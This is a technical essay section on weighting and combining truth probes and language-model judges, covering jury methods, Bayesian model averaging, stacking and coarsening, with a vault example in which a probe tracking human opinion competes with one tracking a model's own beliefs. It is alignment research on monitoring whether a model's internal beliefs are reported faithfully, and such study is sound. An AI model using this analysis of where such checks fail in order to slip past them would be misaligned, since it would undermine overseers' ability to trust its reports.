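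Averaging should also make a detector more cautious when its members disagree. On the mixture of mathematics and political value judgments, however, the ensembles were overconfident too. Their relative confidence, which is the mathematics' share of the variance in the scores, stayed below 60%. The formula is

relative confidence = ½ Var(M) / [½ Var(M) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_M − μ_P)²]

M and P are the scores for mathematics and politics, and μ_M and μ_P are their means. If the means are equal, a relative confidence below 60% implies that the standard deviation of the political scores is at least 82% of that of the mathematics scores. If it were half, the relative confidence would be 80%.

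A low value can also come from a difference between the means, as it did for CCS, which partly sorted the texts by dataset. An ensemble of principal components with easy-set weights instead did not separate correct from incorrect mathematics well. Few-shot prompting, with examples that the model itself had labelled, separated the two well but was overconfident about politics.

The ensemble averages 0.5 only if its probes disagree and have similar influence, as the two opposed probes did in the vault example. If most of the 128 scores reflect the same few prominent features, or if a few probes dominate the sum, the ensemble will be as confident as a single probe, even with many members.

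### A jury of language models

Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, combined whole language models instead of probes and estimated their weights without labels. They used nine models with up to 3 billion parameters and 1,560 questions, mostly multiple-choice. Their method is a simplified version of the Dawid–Skene model, which statisticians developed to combine unreliable annotators' judgments.

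It assumes that each question has one true answer, which is hidden. Each language model gives this answer with a fixed probability π, its reliability, and otherwise picks one of the other candidate answers at random. Given the true answer, the models make their errors independently. The estimation starts by guessing that every reliability is 0.6 and uses the models' answers to compute how probable each candidate answer is. It then sets each model's reliability to the average probability of the answers it gave, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. With m other candidate answers, a model's weight is

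w = log[π m / (1 − π)]

On a question with four options, a model with a reliability of 0.75 gets a weight of log 9, or about 2.2. A reliability of 0.25, the same as guessing, gives a weight of zero, and anything lower gives a negative weight.

Majority voting answered 63.0% of the questions correctly. Averaging each model's full distribution over answers, instead of counting only its top choice, raised this to 71.4%, and adding the estimated weights raised it to 76.9%. The best single model scored 75.0%. When Rozza and colleagues kept the same rule but measured the reliabilities on labelled questions, they got 76.2%, which was not significantly different from 76.9% once they allowed for variation from refitting.

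The larger gain came from keeping the models' uncertainty, which any average of probabilities does. The gain from weighting probably depends on how much the members differ. These nine models ranged from 24.4% to 75.0% on their own, so ignoring the worst could help a lot. Weighting would help much less with truth probes that have accuracies of 91% and 92%.

The jury method's weights don't concentrate on a single model as the number of questions grows. On true/false questions, models with reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.94 get weights of 2.94 and 2.75, and more questions only make these estimates more precise. Unlike BMA, the jury method allows for any model to get a question wrong, so it combines models in Minka's sense.

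### When most voters share a mistake

The jury method doesn't model what people believe separately from what is true. Its "true answer" is whichever single hidden variable best explains the voters' agreement. If most of the voters track human opinion, that variable will be human opinion.

Suppose nine truth probes classify 1,000 statements. Six track human opinion and three track the model's beliefs, and the two groups disagree on 100 statements that people get wrong. The method first treats all nine probes as equally reliable, so the six outvote the three. On the next pass, it therefore estimates that the six are right about nearly everything and the three are wrong about the 100. After a few more passes, the six reach 0.98, the maximum reliability that Rozza and colleagues allow, and get weights of 3.9. The three end up near 0.9 and get weights of 2.2. On a disputed statement, the odds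 in favour of the human error are then about 19 million to 1. A million more statements of the same kind wouldn't change this, but replacing two of the human-opinion probes with belief probes would reverse it, because the outcome depends on how many probes of each kind the search returned.

With true/false verdicts, reversing every hidden answer and replacing each reliability π with 1 − π leaves the probability of the observed verdicts unchanged, so agreement alone can't distinguish probes that are usually right from probes that are usually wrong. Rozza and colleagues prove that their method can recover the reliabilities in principle, but the proof requires at least three candidate answers, so it doesn't cover true/false verdicts. Even with more candidate answers, they found a solution that fitted the data better than the one they used but answered only about 9% of the questions correctly.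 This occurred when each model gave only one answer per question. Their method avoided that solution because its usual starting point happened to lead to a different one.

When two models in their data were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 10 to 12 percentage points more often than independent errors would predict, whether or not the models came from the same family. The researchers tried adding a second hidden variable for a tempting wrong answer that could attract a whole group of models, but this lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.6 points. The added variable is close to a separate variable for human opinion. The method was also overconfident, partly because it treated eight samples from the same model as eight independent pieces of evidence. Its average confidence in its chosen answer was 99.1%, while its accuracy was 76.9%.

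Other measurements suggest that this dependence is widespread. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models acting as judges. By the formula for correlated labels, ten such judges provide about as much evidence as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or 3.5, independent ones. The dependence was stronger among the accurate frontier models they tested, including models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Probes that all read one network's activations seem likely to be at least as dependent, although none of these studies tested probes.

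Agreement can still be very informative. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement between different language models was the best available way to choose among candidate solutions on every benchmark tested, and attributes this to differences in the models' errors. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, selecting by agreement did as well as a perfect selector. But a competition problem has many possible wrong answers, so two models that make unrelated mistakes will rarely give the same one, whereas two truth probes that are both wrong about a statement always agree because there is only one wrong verdict.

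*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) tested what happens when many voters share the same errors. Thirteen agents based on five language models answered multiple-choice questions, and six of the agents were versions of the same weak model. On questions from many academic subjects, the Dawid–Skene model scored 50.0% and majority voting scored 62.4%. Dawid–Skene ranked the weak agents as the most reliable, and its answers matched their most common answer on 98.8% of questions, although that answer was right only 47% of the time. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong options are popular misconceptions, Dawid–Skene scored 55.1% and majority voting scored 65.0%.

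Berti-Equille then divided each agent's vote by the number of agents based on the same model, which is much like splitting a prior among copies of a probe. This raised accuracy on the academic questions to 71.6%, but on TruthfulQA it scored 58.6%, below majority voting. To find out when the correction works, she tested it on many smaller random groups of agents. On the academic questions, it beat majority voting in 98% of groups where the largest set of related agents was weaker than the rest, but lost in 84% of groups where the largest set was the strongest. She tried two ways to tell these cases apart without labels, and across all the benchmarks neither did much better than chance. Grouping truth probes by their verdicts raises the same problem, because the largest group might track either belief or opinion.

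Choosing the single best agent on 20 labelled questions beat these corrections and every other method of combining agents on three of the four benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. One agent was well ahead of most of the others, so collapsing onto a single candidate was right in this case. But the labels were correct even on questions where a misconception is popular. Labels written by people who hold those misconceptions would have favoured agents that repeat them.

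## Which rules keep several candidates in play, and do they help?

When BMA collapses onto one truth probe, that probe may not be the right one. Statisticians have proposed several rules that keep more than one candidate. Some choose weights that make the mixture predict well, while others weaken the evidence that drives BMA towards a single candidate. These rules can correct for BMA's assumption that one candidate explains everything, but they all still use the labels to set the weights, so they can't correct for labels that favour the wrong probe.

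### Stacking

Stacking chooses the weights that maximise

(1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ pₖ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where the weights can't be negative and must sum to one. Yao and colleagues use this version, which scores the whole predicted distribution. Earlier versions combined point predictions and minimised squared error. When the candidates still have to be fitted, each label's probability must come from a fit that left that label out. A trained probe scored on held-out labels needs no refitting.

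In the collapse example, probes Q and R each gave their verdicts a probability of 0.8, and the labels matched Q in 105 of their 200 disagreements and R in 95. If Q has weight w, the mixture gives a label that matches Q's verdict a probability of 0.2 + 0.6w. Stacking's objective is highest when this probability equals the share of disagreements in which the label matched Q, 0.525, so Q's weight is 0.54. BMA gave odds of a million to one in favor of Q on the same labels. With ten times as many labels in the same proportions, Q's stacking weight is still 0.54, while BMA's odds reach 10⁶⁰ to one. Stacking would give Q all the weight only if the labels matched Q in at least 80% of the disagreements.

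Reichelt and colleagues explain that a stacking weight, unlike a BMA weight, estimates the probability that a new data point comes from a given candidate. Stacking is also less sensitive to labels that repeat one another. Copying every label ten times leaves the stacking weights unchanged but raises BMA's odds between candidates to the tenth power.

Yao and colleagues compared BMA with stacking on data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4, using eight candidates with means 1 to 8 and the correct variance. BMA converges on the candidate with mean 3, while stacking keeps a combination. Stacking predicted new data better except in extremely small samples. They then fixed the sample at 15 points and kept adding copies of the candidate with mean 4. BMA's predictions got worse because each copy received its own share of the prior, while stacking's hardly changed.

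They also simulated regressions with 15 relevant variables. When each candidate used only one variable, so none was correct, stacking did best, and BMA's advantage over picking a single model vanished as the data grew. When the candidates included the full model, almost every method found it in large samples, but BMA did not, because of the priors on the regression coefficients. Trained probes would avoid this problem because their directions are fixed. In this second simulation, stacking was unstable with very few data points.

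In Clarke's comparison, BMA beat stacking when the true model was on the list. Stacking's largest advantage came when the true model combined variables from two of the three candidates with one variable that no candidate included. The average squared error was then 0.38 for stacking and 0.56 for BMA. Clarke suggests first stacking a list of very different candidates, then narrowing the list to models near the stacked average, and using BMA only at the end. For truth probes, the labels would guide the narrowing too, so this procedure could discard B before BMA is used.

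### Ties and shared mistakes

If B and H agree on the probability of every label, the sum inside the logarithm doesn't depend on the weights. The weights are then determined by the regulariser (an extra term that penalises some weights more than others) or by the optimiser's starting point. With 20 copies of H and one B, an optimiser that starts from equal weights stays there, leaving B with a weight of 1/21. Stacking therefore loses its resistance to copies when the labels can't separate the candidates.

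When labellers share mistakes, their labels clearly favour H. Suppose again that B and H give their verdicts a probability of 0.9, and that they disagree on only three labels, all of which reflect misconceptions held by the labellers. H matches all three, so stacking gives it a weight of exactly 1, slightly more than BMA's 0.9986. Stacking keeps both probes only if each matches the labels in a reasonable share of the disagreements. If H matched six out of ten, its stacking weight would be 0.625, compared with 0.988 under BMA.

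### Pseudo-BMA and the Bayesian bootstrap

Pseudo-BMA keeps BMA's exponential weights but replaces the likelihood with a leave-one-out score:

wₖ = exp(Sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ), where Sₖ = Σᵢ log pₖ(yᵢ | all labels except yᵢ)

Pseudo-BMA scores how well each candidate predicts a label when that label is left out of the fitting, which matters for models that learn from the labels. Leaving out a label doesn't change a probe that is already trained, so for these probes pseudo-BMA is the same as BMA with equal priors and concentrates its weight on one candidate just as fast.

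The bootstrapped version, pseudo-BMA+, accounts for how the scores might differ with another sample of labels. It draws n random numbers that sum to one, with every such set equally likely, and multiplies them by n. It uses these numbers to weight each label, then computes the exponential weights from the reweighted scores. It repeats this for many draws and averages the resulting weights.

For the 105 to 95 split, the log-odds in favour of Q average 13.9 nats across draws, with a standard deviation of 19.6, so some draws favour R heavily. Q's average weight is about 0.76, which is much closer to how often Q would win again on fresh labels. But the bootstrap treats labels as independent, so copying every label ten times would raise Q's weight to about 0.99.

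The bootstrap can only reweight labels already collected. If all three disagreements favour H, every draw does too, and H's average weight is about 0.97. In Yao and colleagues' simulations where no candidate was correct, pseudo-BMA+ beat ordinary pseudo-BMA but did worse than stacking. They recommend pseudo-BMA+ mainly as an alternative to stacking that needs less computation, or as a starting point for it.

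### Tempering the likelihood

Tempering raises each candidate's likelihood to a power τ between 0 and 1:

wₖ ∝ πₖ Lₖ^τ

The power multiplies every log Bayes factor by τ. With τ = 0.1, the million-to-one odds for Q become 4 to 1. But with ten times as many labels in the same proportions, the odds return to a million to one, so a fixed power only delays the collapse onto one candidate.

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, proved a related result for models whose posteriors concentrate as data accumulate. The power can affect predictions in small samples, but makes no meaningful difference in moderate or large ones, whether or not the model is correct. The power is also hard to choose by cross-validation. In their simulations with few data points, the best-scoring power was usually either zero, which gives the data no weight, or infinite, which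 gives the prior no weight.

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, make the power shrink as the sample grows. They assume that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of data that the model could have produced, and they condition on the two being close instead of identical. For one measure of closeness, this amounts approximately to tempering with

τ = 1 / (1 + n/α)

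The evidence then counts as if there were nτ labels, which is never more than α. In the coin example, to tolerate a shift of about 0.02 in the frequency of heads, one would set α to 1,250. If a fair coin's results were corrupted so that heads came up 51% of the time, the ordinary posterior would eventually reject fairness, but the coarsened one would not. Both would reject it if heads came up 56% of the time.

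Coarsening limits the damage from misconceptions that recur at a steady rate. With one shared misconception in every 500 labels, 5,000 labels gave H odds of 3.5 billion to 1 under BMA. Coarsening with α = 100 reduces these odds to about 1.5 to 1, and more labels barely change them. Coarsening also weakens good evidence. If ten correct labels out of 1,000 favour B and the probes agree on the rest, the odds for B are 3.5 billion to 1 under BMA and about 7 to 1 under coarsening.

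Most of that reduction comes from the 990 labels on which the probes agree. With only the ten decisive labels, n would have been 10 and B's coarsened odds about 470 million to 1. Counting only the statements on which the verdicts differ would avoid this, though α would then need a new justification. Tempering also makes a simplicity prior more important, because it weakens the labels' influence but not the prior's. Overturning a 10-bit prior advantage for H normally takes four decisive labels, but would take 35 when n = 1,000 and α = 100. Miller and Dunson acknowledge that a coarsened posterior can be more spread out than desired, for instance when the data are less corrupted than expected.

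### A prior on combinations

Minka proposes keeping Bayesian averaging but changing the hypotheses. Each hypothesis is then a combination of candidates, with mixing weights v = (v₁, …, v_K), instead of a single candidate. Its posterior probability is

p(v | D) ∝ p(v) Πᵢ Σₖ vₖ pₖ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

and the prediction averages over all the combinations. More labels still make the posterior concentrate, but it concentrates on the best combination, which in the circles example is the equal vote.

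With a uniform prior on Q's share of the mixture and a 105 to 95 split, the posterior for that share has a mean of 0.54 and a standard deviation of about 0.06. Stacking gives nearly the same estimate but no measure of its uncertainty. The methods differ more when there are few informative labels. After three labels in favour of H and none for B, the posterior mean of H's share is 0.78, while stacking gives H a share of 1. If the probes tie on every label, the posterior equals the prior.

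Monteith and colleagues tested this idea, which they call Bayesian model combination, on their 50 datasets. A simple version that compared linear combinations of decision trees averaged 83.9% accuracy. Another version, which sampled mixing weights at random and then resampled around the most probable ones, averaged 84.0%. Both clearly beat BMA, which averaged 81.6%, but only slightly beat boosting, which trains each new tree to correct earlier mistakes and averaged 83.6%. These accuracies are for predicting labels drawn from the same source as the training labels, which is the easier part of the problem for B and H.

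### Two recent proposals

BMA and stacking can both be written as optimisation problems, and two recent methods combine parts of each. BMA's weights minimise

Σₖ wₖ Σᵢ [−log pₖ(yᵢ | xᵢ)] + KL(w ‖ π)

where the last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises weights that are far from the prior. The first term is an average of the candidates' separate losses, so as labels accumulate it favours putting all the weight on the candidate with the smallest loss. The new methods average the predictions before taking the logarithm:

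−Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ pₖ(yᵢ | xᵢ) + KL(w ‖ π)

This is the stacking objective with a prior added. The fit term grows with the number of labels while the penalty doesn't, so the weights approach the stacking weights in large samples. If B and H tie on every label, the weights equal the prior π, so the choice between them depends entirely on π.

*A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (Vassend, 2026) uses a prior that penalises models for overfitting. The prior gives less weight to models with higher estimated optimism, the amount by which a model's fit to the training data overstates its fit to new data. Vassend used the method to combine six kinds of classifier on 12 datasets, and it had a better log score than all five other weighting methods on nine of them. Its average loss was 0.337, against 0.341 for ordinary stacking and 0.344 for exponential weights like BMA's.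 In regression simulations, it clearly beat stacking only in very small samples.

Trained probes scored on held-out labels should have almost no optimism, so this prior would be nearly flat. Vassend notes that the prior can be chosen freely when overfitting is negligible, so a simplicity prior would be allowed. On a tie, any preference for H in that simplicity prior would then return.

*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* develops the same change for models with continuous parameters, multiplying the fit term by λ/n, where λ is a learning rate. Each parameter setting's weight reflects the share of the data it describes best. In one example, the true regression coefficient is +2 for half of the data points and −2 for the other half. The new posterior gives weight to both values, whereas a standard posterior for a model with a single coefficient can't represent the split.

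The paper also proves when the method helps. If one setting generated the data, the method predicts about as well as a standard posterior. If a mixture would predict better than every single setting, the method has strictly lower expected error than the standard posterior in large samples. If no mixture beats the best single setting, averaging has no advantage, even though the model is wrong.

For continuous models, the new posterior has no explicit formula, which makes it hard to compute. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) approximates it by sampling groups of m parameter settings at once. With the logarithmic score, the approximation is a tempered Bayesian posterior over equally weighted mixtures of m settings, close to Minka's proposal. A short list of probes doesn't need this sampling, because the problem has only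 a few weights and a single best solution.

### The same three mistakes under each rule

The table shows the results of applying these rules to 1,000 labels that include three shared misconceptions. B and H agree on all the other labels. The last column gives the resulting probability that the diamond is still in the vault. B assigns 0.1 to this outcome, and H assigns 0.9.

| Rule | Weight on H | Average for the vault statement |
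|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| BMA or pseudo-BMA | 0.9986 | 0.90 |
| Pseudo-BMA+ | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Stacking objective with a flat prior (λ = n) | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Uniform prior on combinations | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Coarsening with α = 100 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Stacking objective with a flat prior (λ = √n) | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Every rule that uses the labels shifts weight towards H. The rules that shift it least do so because a setting limits how far three labels can move the weights, and that setting would limit three correct labels just as much. Under the theory in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, λ should grow roughly as the square root of n, which for these labels gives a weight close to the prior. The prior on combinations gives a moderate average only while there are few shared misconceptions, since eight would bring it to 0.81. Equal weights ignore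 the labels, and Reichelt and colleagues found that they sometimes beat BMA but can also do very badly, for instance when most of the candidates are poor.

A mixture can predict labels very well without tracking anything the model believes. Suppose the labellers follow popular opinion on medical questions but look up the answers to chemistry questions, a subject the model knows well. H fits the medical labels and B fits the chemistry labels, so a mixture can predict the labels better than either probe alone. If the weights are equal, the mixture gives the vault statement a probability of 0.5, although the model's own probability is 0.1 and a person's would be 0.9. The theorems about prediction guarantee a good match only to labels like the ones used for fitting, so they don't cover a vault where nobody can supply the label.

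### What the number does to a decision

Suppose someone is deciding whether to send the guards home, based on the claim that the diamond is safe. Sending them home if the claim is false has a loss of 4, and keeping them if it is true has a loss of 1. If the claim has probability p, the expected loss is 4(1 − p) for sending them home and p for keeping them, so sending them home is better when p is above 0.8.

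The collapsed average of 0.90 supports acting, which has an expected loss of 0.4, compared with 0.9 for declining. Equal weights give an average of 0.5 and support declining, because the expected loss is then 2 for acting and 0.5 for declining. A worst-case rule uses the lowest probability from any candidate, here 0.1, and also supports declining. The interval from 0.1 to 0.9 spans the threshold, so it doesn't support acting without some further reason to trust H.

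The average passes 0.8 only when the weight on H exceeds 87.5%. If BMA starts from equal weights, one mistaken label raises H's weight to 0.9 and the claim's probability to 0.82. In the table, the first four rules support acting and the others don't. Someone who sees the separate verdicts can ask whether they are at least 87.5% sure that H, and not B, is right about this claim. BMA's 0.9986 measures how well H explains the labels on other statements, so it can't be used as that level of confidence.

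An average of 0.5 can also mean either that both probes are unsure or that one gives 0.1 and the other 0.9. Declining has the same expected cost in both cases, but the value of further investigation differs. If the probes conflict and each is equally likely to be right, finding out which one to trust lowers the expected cost from 0.5 to 0.25, because the person would then decline at an expected cost of 0.1 if B is right and act at an expected cost of 0.4 if H is right. If both probes give 0.5, finding out which to trust changes nothing, and the person needs new evidence about the diamond instead. Reporting each probe's verdict and weight lets the reader tell these cases apart.

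### The cost of caution

The worst-case rule protects against H's mistake in the vault, but it lets any one candidate block an action. A probe with its sign reversed might assign 0.1 to every true claim that the other probes put at 0.9. The worst-case rule would then block action on all of those claims, however many good probes were on the list. An equally weighted average would exceed 0.8 with at least eight good probes and one bad one. Even a candidate that always answers 0.5, which is fairly harmless in an average, would block every action under the worst-case rule.

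Longer lists make it more likely that at least one probe will wrongly score a true claim as doubtful. If each of 20 probes did this for 5% of true claims, and their errors were independent, at least one probe would do it for 64% of true claims. The figure would be lower for near-copies, which would make many of the same errors. An interval has the same weakness, since one bad probe can make it too wide to be useful. A narrow interval can also be wrong, because every probe on the list may share the same mistake.

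A more practical rule would use the trusted labels to exclude candidates without ranking those that remain. For example, it could drop every probe with an accuracy below 90% and apply the worst-case rule to the rest. This would remove the reversed probe and the one that always answers 0.5, but keep both B and H, since three errors in 1,000 labels are not enough to exclude B. The remaining loss would come from declining true claims that H endorses and B rejects. Under the assumptions in this example, declining all the claims that H endorses and B rejects loses less than acting on all of them if more than one in five is false. Someone could estimate that fraction by investigating a random sample of these claims, provided the investigation can uncover mistakes that people would normally miss.
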